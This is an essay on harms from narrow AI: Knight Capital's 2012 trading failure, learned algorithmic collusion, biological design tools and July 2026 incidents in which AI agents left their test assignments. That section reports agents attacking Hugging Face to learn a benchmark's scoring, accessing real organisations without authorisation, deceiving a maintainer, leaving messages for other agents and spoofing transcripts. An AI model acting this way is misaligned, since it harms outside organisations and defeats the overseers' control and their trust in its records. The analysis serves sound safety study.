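The program at fault took orders from Knight's customers, split them into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. It did not choose investments. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, a program like this has to count the shares bought so far and stop at 1,000. An old function in Knight's program, called Power Peg, once had a counter for this. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders after a customer's order was complete if anything switched it on.

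In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy it to one of Knight's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight was left owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold short. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute the program ran.

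Because of Knight's trades, some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and helped move the price by over 5%. In 37 of those, they made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Once the surge of orders began, staff tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. They guessed that the new code had caused the problem and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started to run Power Peg as well.

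*Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that losses from the error pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The fine was the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

Knight's losses came from a copying mistake and a function the company had abandoned nine years earlier, not from a gain in capability. A router that found better prices would have done no more harm, although a faster one might have lost more money before anyone disconnected it. The accident was about equally likely whether or not AI is generally dangerous, so it is almost no evidence either way.

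The SEC thought that simple precautions would have been enough. A second technician could have noticed the missing server, and a check comparing the orders leaving the program with the orders entering it could have caught the mismatch. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not connected to the program that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits either, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

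Knight had an earlier failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems might fail in a similar way.

### Speed, size and links between programs

The two cases suggest a simple way to think about how narrow software does large harm. For a program that repeats an error, as Knight's did,

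loss = loss per minute × minutes until someone stops it

Knight's program made about 1,500 trades a second, while a clerk who misread an instruction might make a few bad trades before a colleague noticed. People took 45 minutes to stop the program, which would be quick for most office mistakes. If an automatic check had stopped it within ten seconds, Knight would have lost less than $2 million at the same rate.

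An order's size matters relative to how much other traders are willing to take on the other side. The fund's 75,000 contracts were a small part of a day's trading, but more than twelve times what all the E-mini's middlemen combined would hold.

Programs are also linked, because each one reacts to prices that the others help to set. Suppose every $1 of selling pushes prices down far enough to trigger another g dollars of automatic selling. That selling triggers more, and the total is

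total selling = 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. If g is 0.5, the first dollar leads to $2 of selling in all. If g is 0.9, it leads to $10. At 1 or more, the selling does not die out until something outside the loop interrupts it. When buyers withdraw, each sale moves the price further and g rises, so the same programs can be harmless in the morning and dangerous in the afternoon. The programs' skill at forecasting prices does not appear in the formula at all.

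Harm of this kind is hard to predict by examining narrow programs one at a time. The owner of a stop-loss order knows what it will do, and so does the owner of a program that sells 9% of trading volume, but neither knows how many other programs are running. Exchanges and brokers use several safeguards against such harm.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each order before it leaves the broker | A wrong price, an excessive size or a duplicate | A genuine order that is too big for the market |
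| Limit on the broker's total exposure | Total holdings and open orders above a set amount | Harm to other traders before the broker reaches the limit |
| Pause in one security | A large price move in a short time | Selling that shifts to linked markets |
| Halt of the whole stock market | A large fall in a share index | A collapse in a few shares |

The E-mini's pause works without anyone knowing why the price is falling. It begins when a chain of stop orders would otherwise move the price more than six index points. For five seconds traders can place, change and cancel orders, but no trades happen. The exchange then sets a new price by auction, as it does every morning. The delay gives people and programs time to place buy orders, which lowers g.

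After 2010, US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and tightened the rules for the whole market. Trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. The 7% threshold triggered a halt four times in March 2020, when investors were reacting to the pandemic. Pauses can also cause problems. On one morning in August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual securities more than a thousand times, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares were not trading.

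Such measures depend on knowing in advance what to watch. An exchange can track how far a price has moved, and a broker can track how many shares it owes, because every action a trading program takes shows up in those numbers.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Programs that set prices or trade by reinforcement learning are the strongest objection to calling narrow software predictable. In simulations, they have learned to act like a cartel without being told to.

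Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products. In each period a program for each firm picks one of 15 prices, sees what the other charged, and earns a profit. There are 225 possible pairs of prices, and for each pair the program keeps an estimate of how well each of the 15 prices would do next. That makes 3,375 numbers, a tiny program by current standards. It updates them by a method called Q-learning:

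new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives to later profits. At first the program often picks prices at random to test their effects, and it does so less often over time. The programs cannot send each other messages, and their code contains nothing about the rival's interests.

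Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0%, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100%, the profit if both firms acted as a single monopoly. The programs typically reached between 70% and 90%. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High profits alone would be weak evidence of collusion, since a badly trained program might charge too much by accident. So the experiment forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices went back up over the next few periods. The response punished the price cut, which is how human cartels deter their members from undercutting each other.

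Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether trading programs might do the same. They built a model of a market and replaced its informed speculators with programs that learn by trial and error. According to Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, these programs also use Q-learning, and the market is an endlessly repeated version of a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle. In that model, some traders know what an asset is worth, others trade at random, and the price responds to everyone's combined orders.

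An informed trader has a reason to hold back, because a big order moves the price and reveals what the trader knows. Two such traders would gain by holding back together. Suppose both know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every thousand shares bought raises the price by $1.

| What the two programs do | Program A's profit | Program B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back and buy 2,500 shares | $12,500 | $12,500 |
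| A buys 3,750 while B still buys 2,500 | $14,063 | $9,375 |
| Both compete and buy 3,333 | $11,111 | $11,111 |

Each program would gain in the short run by buying more, so the programs keep holding back only if something discourages extra buying. Dou and colleagues found that their programs kept profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent", and identified two ways this happened.

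One is a *price-trigger strategy*, in which a program watches the price because it cannot see its rival's orders. If the price moves more than it should, the program trades aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable for the rival. Dou and colleagues report that this happens when there is little random trading to obscure the signal and many investors trade without considering information about the asset's value.

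The other way, which Dou and colleagues call *over-pruning*, requires no strategy. It is a bias in learning that makes a program abandon good options too early. Suppose a cautious order always earns $10, while a bold one earns $30 or loses $6 with equal probability, for an average of $12. A program with α at one half, which ignores later profits, starts with the correct estimate of $12 for the bold order and then happens to lose $6. Its new estimate is $3, so it switches to the cautious order. Once it has stopped experimenting, it never finds out that the bold order was better. If the rival's program makes the same mistake, both hold back and profit from it. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues attribute this to artificial "stupidity" and report that it persists where price-trigger strategies do not.

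Better trading software could increase or reduce collusion, depending on the kind. Detecting and punishing a rival takes some skill, so better programs might sustain more of the collusion that relies on punishment. The other kind arises when programs abandon good options. A better learner would be less likely to do that, so this kind should shrink as programs improve.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means making a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was none. The objection is fair, and it matters legally because cartel law in most countries requires an agreement. But the people on the other side of the trades pay the same inflated prices whether or not there was an agreement.

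Whether real programs would behave like the simulated ones is less clear. Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, while costs and demand stayed fixed and the rival used the same method. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than a thousand years to complete 500,000 periods. A program that acts once a minute would need less than a year, so this objection is much weaker for trading than for shops. But real markets have more participants than the simulations, owners revise their programs, and conditions change before the learning settles. Dou and colleagues call their simulated market a "theoretical laboratory", so its results show that such behaviour can arise, but not how common it is.

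Even with these doubts, the simulations show that people cannot always predict what a narrow program will do from knowing its task. The designer of one of these programs could list every price it might charge and still not foresee that it would punish a rival for undercutting. Since the program can only set prices, a competition authority at least knows what to look for, but it may struggle to prove that prices are too high because it cannot observe what the competitive price would have been.

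Financial authorities have begun to take the possibility seriously. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that trading models might learn that market stress raises their profits and act to cause it. It added that the models could collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending it or noticing. Two months earlier, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had described a similar scenario for agents built on generative AI, which includes language models. If told to maximise profit, such agents might settle on the same strategies and end up manipulating markets together. Neither warning reported an actual case.

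How much a language model changes the risk depends on what a firm connects it to. If the model only reads news stories and passes a score to an ordinary trading program, the system can still only place and cancel orders. If the firm gives it email, a web browser and a command line for research, it might also try to move a price by contacting people or publishing something false. An exchange's trading pauses and a broker's order limits would not cover those actions.

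### Agents that left their assignments

On several occasions in July 2026, AI agents in computer security tests went beyond their assignments and acted against real organisations. The agents were general-purpose language models with access to computers.

| Source of the report | What the testers assigned | What fell outside it | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on OpenAI's agents | A cybersecurity benchmark, with each agent working alone | Agents exchanged messages and attacked Hugging Face, the website for sharing models | OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated |
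| Anthropic, on its own models | Security exercises in a sealed environment | Unauthorised access to three real organisations | An error in the set-up left the internet within reach |
| AISI, on models from several companies | A security challenge on a practice network | Actions against real people and organisations | Open internet access, with some safety filters switched off |

The first and largest incident, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days. The agents coordinated it on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to METR figures cited in noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

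According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. On either account, they attacked another organisation to get a good score. This resembles the earlier example of an agent that wins a chess game by overwriting the file that stores the position.

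The clearest numbers come from AISI's incident. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the institute ran an evaluation 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. Agents typically had to find a protected piece of data on a practice network. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real targets on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, whose security skills had exceeded the trend.

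In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project and deceived its maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also tried to influence other automated AI systems, and one left messages that later agents found and used. In its technical report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful and says it knows of no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

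Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the agents' deception arose "as a by-product of pursuing the task". Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. To predict the deception from the assignment, a tester would have had to think of every person whose cooperation might be useful.

The test conditions make these incidents harder to interpret. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions to learn what they could do for an attacker. In a statement quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, AISI admits that its evaluation design partly made the behaviour possible. AISI also cannot tell when the agents understood that their targets were real. An agent may attack a real company because it believes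 the attack is a harmless part of an exercise.

Anthropic's cases show how much that belief may matter. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, so a model that reached a real company's systems had some reason to think those systems were part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models recognised that the systems were real but kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, then persuaded itself it was in a simulation after all. The newest, a research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

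The rates are not comparable either. AISI found unsanctioned action in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found three incidents in the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or one in 47,000. AISI gave the model a route to the internet, but most of Anthropic's runs presumably did not. Neither figure estimates how often an agent would act this way in an office with its filters on.

The Knight case partly answers the complaint that these tests lacked normal safeguards. Knight's program also ran without the limits it should have had, and it did enormous damage, but it only placed orders to buy or sell shares. The agents in these tests, with their limits loosened, wrote code, contacted strangers and left instructions for other agents. Missing safeguards explain why harm was possible in both cases, but not why the agents took a wider variety of actions.

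It is hard to say whether a more capable agent would have done more harm. Mythos 5's share of AISI's 19 actions suggests that stronger models may go further, but it could also reflect how many runs each model had or how each company trained its model. The attempt on the open-source project failed because a person was not fooled, so a more persuasive agent might have succeeded. But Anthropic's newest model behaved best of the three. Judging what is real is also a capability, and improving it could prevent some of these incidents.

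The things that stopped the agents were also less orderly than an exchange's trading pause, and included an alert maintainer, a security team that noticed odd data traffic, and a model's own reasoning. None of these was a preset limit on the quantity that mattered, and it is hard to see what that quantity would be.

METR reported in June 2026 that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to have finished them. Reassuringly, it knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. The July incidents happened after that report but seem to fit the same description.

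METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst. Its own investigation shows how much that would depend on the companies' cooperation. Three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. According to the noze summary, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so even the agents' own records needed checking.

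## Specialised tools that are dangerous in their own field

The agents in the July 2026 incidents were hard to contain partly because they could act in so many ways. A program can be dangerous without that freedom. For example, one that can only design molecules might design a poison.

Policy researchers raise this objection mostly about *biological tools*, AI programs trained on biological data for scientific work. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, call these tools "narrow but highly capable" and warn that people could misuse them at several steps in developing a bioweapon. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that some of them may pose greater risks than chatbots. A chatbot might help a novice do what experts already can, while a specialised tool might help experts do something nobody could do before.

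How much harm a narrow program can do depends on what its domain contains. The worst a chess move can do is lose the game, so a stronger engine only gives its user better chess. Possible molecules include medicines, dyes and nerve agents, so a program that better predicts what molecules do may make all of these easier to find.

Such harm would still count as local, like the harm from a trading program. But if someone made and released a designed virus that spread between people, it could reach every country.

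### A drug-design program turned towards poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, uses AI to look for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited it to explain how someone might misuse such software. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues set one of their own programs to look for toxic molecules, and they published the result in 2022.

According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the program proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours, including a known nerve agent. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* adds that the list contained other known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic than the nerve agent. The team made none of them and decided not to narrow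 the list.

The experiment revealed a hazard that already existed, because it did not make the program more capable. A program that helps chemists avoid toxic drugs has to estimate toxicity, and someone looking for poisons could use the same estimates. Better estimates would make the medicines safer and the list of poisons more reliable. By contrast, a chess engine with its goal reversed would only try to lose quickly.

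The figure of 40,000 overstates the danger because it counts predictions. Nobody knows how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted, or stable, or possible to make. The list also includes weapons that were already known. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher quoted in Scientific American, says that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist quoted in the same article, thinks the speed of generating candidates could still help a weapons maker.

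### Proteins and the screening of DNA orders

Many companies that make DNA to order use screening software to flag potentially dangerous orders. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) checked whether this software could recognise hazardous proteins that an AI program had redesigned. They wanted to find any weakness before someone exploited it.

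WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that an AI program produced more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and that screening software missed thousands of them. Researchers then worked with the software's suppliers on an update, which caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

The study shows that better protein design had made an existing safeguard less effective, so it is better evidence that a capability gain can cause trouble than the list of toxic molecules is. It also shows that defenders could quickly restore much of the safeguard's effectiveness. The study did not test whether the proteins in the missed 3% would work, so it is unclear how serious those misses are.

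### What assessments of biological tools found

Two demonstrations can't show how common such hazards are. RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed 57 leading biological tools for their potential for misuse. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that someone should look at each case more closely, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The other 29, about half, received neither rating. All 57 are specialised, so specialisation alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a tool is. The ratings cover what people might do with a tool, not how likely anyone is to do it.

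*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an expert assessment by the US National Academies, examined what specialised AI tools could add to three kinds of harmful project.

| Harmful use | What the tools could do in early 2025 | What limited the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other single molecules | Design and redesign them | The harm would probably stay within one locality |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Possibly predict a few specific features | Too little data, and very complex biology |
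| Designing a virus from scratch | Nothing available could do it | No known dataset for training such a tool |

The tools were most capable where the possible harm was smallest. Differences in the available data explain much of this pattern. The protein-structure program AlphaFold learned from a public collection of about 200,000 experimentally determined protein structures, and nothing comparable exists for designing viruses. The National Academies therefore recommend monitoring for new datasets. If researchers assemble one that could teach a model a dangerous skill, the government should start testing models for that skill.

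Training data gives a more useful warning of dangerous skills in a narrow tool than in a language model. A developer who trains a narrow tool on a new collection of virus data can tell what kind of skills it is likely to gain, but one who trains a language model on another large batch of web pages has much less idea what it will learn.

### From a design to a working molecule

Most critics of the alarm about biological tools reply that a design on a computer hurts nobody. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), from a community of protein-design researchers, calls the step from a digital design to a working protein the largest barrier to misuse. It adds that many researchers expect a net benefit, because the same tools can help create antitoxins and diagnostic tests. The National Academies agree that AI helps most with ideas and designs,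 and doesn't necessarily make physical production easier.

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this reply in a laboratory in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. They used harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones, had AI tools redesign them, and checked whether the results still worked. A redesigned protein could have nearly the same predicted shape as the original but not work. The tools could not reliably redesign a protein so that it kept working and also escaped the screening software. Testing the designs also took a lot of time, money and technical skill.

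These results make the 75,000 variants less alarming, since many of those that escaped screening may have been useless. But a later abstract of the same study limits the finding to models in common use in early 2024, so the experiment needs repeating with newer models.

Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes how researchers used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs produced working viruses in the laboratory. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that the new viruses are more than 90% similar to existing ones, so the AI varied a known pattern more than it invented a new one. Even so, the result weakens the National Academies' statement that no tool could design a virus. It is much weaker evidence about viruses that spread between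 people, a harder case for which the data are far poorer.

Some security specialists find the remaining barriers less reassuring. In *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran report on an exercise in which senior leaders responded to a fictional pandemic. In the scenario, extremists had used AI to engineer the virus, which killed 60 million people. Technical experts considered this plausible, but the organisers chose the death toll, and such exercises test how leaders respond, not whether a tool can design such a virus.

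Governments can also place a safeguard at the physical step. Under a US policy of 5 November 2026, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools. Like a stock exchange's trading pause, the policy guards against a route to harm that officials know about in advance. But it covers only part of the market, and screening software misses some orders.

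### Models that cover a whole science

Some biological models are hard to classify as narrow or general. Evo 2 learned patterns in genetic code from trillions of DNA building blocks taken from many forms of life, much as a language model learns patterns from text. Researchers can use such a model to study genes and generate new sequences. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes another broad biological model. In 2025, that model produced a new hypothesis about cancer cell behaviour that pointed to a possible treatment.

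Official definitions differ on whether these models are general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues include some of them, while the European Commission's indicative test would presumably exclude a model that outputs only DNA.

The disagreement matters less if we consider new skills separately from new means of acting. A model trained on the DNA of thousands of species could pick up biological skills that its developers never listed, so they have to test for unexpected skills, as the developers of a language model do. But the model only outputs sequences, so it can't email a laboratory or persuade a technician to skip a check, as a general system might.

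Developers may also be able to shape what such a model learns. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, and Gavi reports that the model then did poorly on proteins from human viruses. But one test of one model doesn't show that this will keep working as models improve.

A general-purpose agent that can operate a biological tool combines the tool's skill with the agent's freedom of action. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, attributes the risk to the combination of general AI models, biological data and manufacturing. In the near term, it is most concerned that language models and openly available tools will make the work easier for people who lack the skills. An evaluator who tested the agent and the tool separately might find neither alarming and miss what they can do together.

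### Indirect routes to catastrophe

Narrow AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without designing anything dangerous. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) borrows the term *existential risk factor* from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could lead a country to use nuclear or biological weapons.

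Liu, Lauta and Maas made a related argument in 2018 in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which considers how vulnerable and exposed societies are as well as the hazards they face. According to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, the paper gives examples of how narrow AI could be enough to pose an existential risk.

It is unclear whether these arguments are about better software or about how people use it. To separate the two, we can imagine improving the software without changing its use, and then the reverse. Here are four of the routes in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper, with a rough judgement for each.

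| Route | Better software, same use | Same software, different use |
|---|---|---|
| States race to build military AI | Could speed up the race | Agreements between states could slow it |
| Social media feeds spread false or divisive posts | Might hold people's attention longer and do more harm | Feeds could promote something other than engagement |
| Governments watch their citizens | Would identify and follow people more reliably | Enforced legal limits would reduce the danger |
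| Technology companies gain political power | Might bring them more users and money | Regulation could limit their influence |

How people use the software matters in all four cases. Better software also matters, but mostly because someone is already using it to do harm. A more accurate face-recognition program is convenient on a phone but dangerous when used by a government that arrests protesters. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that the routes they describe do not depend on hypothetical future capabilities. Their argument is therefore a good reason to watch how institutions use AI, but it gives little reason to treat each higher score as a warning.

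Beliefs about AI capability can affect safety even when they are wrong. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that talk of a rival pulling ahead could itself contribute to an arms race. A government that took another country's success at chess or Go as a sign of military strength might neglect safety in order to catch up, even though the game-playing program posed no threat.

The argument is weak because it relies on long causal chains. Social media feeds would have to increase political division, division would have to block an important law, and the missing law would have to make a pandemic or a war much worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no probabilities, but if each step had a hypothetical 30% chance, the whole chain would have a chance of under 3%. They think rivalry between states deserves the most attention, because it affects five of the six sources of risk they consider, but they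 call such comparisons "speculative at best". They also argue that even a small chance is worth reducing when the stakes are this high.

### Judging the domain and the access

Chess engines do only one thing, and nothing in chess is hazardous. Trading programs and molecular design tools are also narrow, but their fields do contain hazards. A large improvement in a molecular design tool could be substantial evidence that someone will soon misuse chemistry (a likelihood ratio well above 1) but very weak evidence that AI is becoming dangerous in general (a ratio close to 1).

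The danger also depends on who can use a program and what its output can directly cause. A trading program's orders take effect in a fraction of a second, which is why Knight Capital lost so much before anyone could stop its program. A molecular design has no physical effect until someone makes the molecule, so a supplier has time to refuse the order. NTI, the organisation that ran the pandemic exercise, proposes that developers set access to each biological tool according to its risk and check that users are legitimate.

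The delay could shrink without any improvement in the design tool. The Congressional Research Service reports that some laboratories can already run experiments with little or no human involvement, and the National Academies expect that better automation may make designs easier to build and test. Connecting a design tool to such a laboratory would make the tool more dangerous without changing its benchmark scores.
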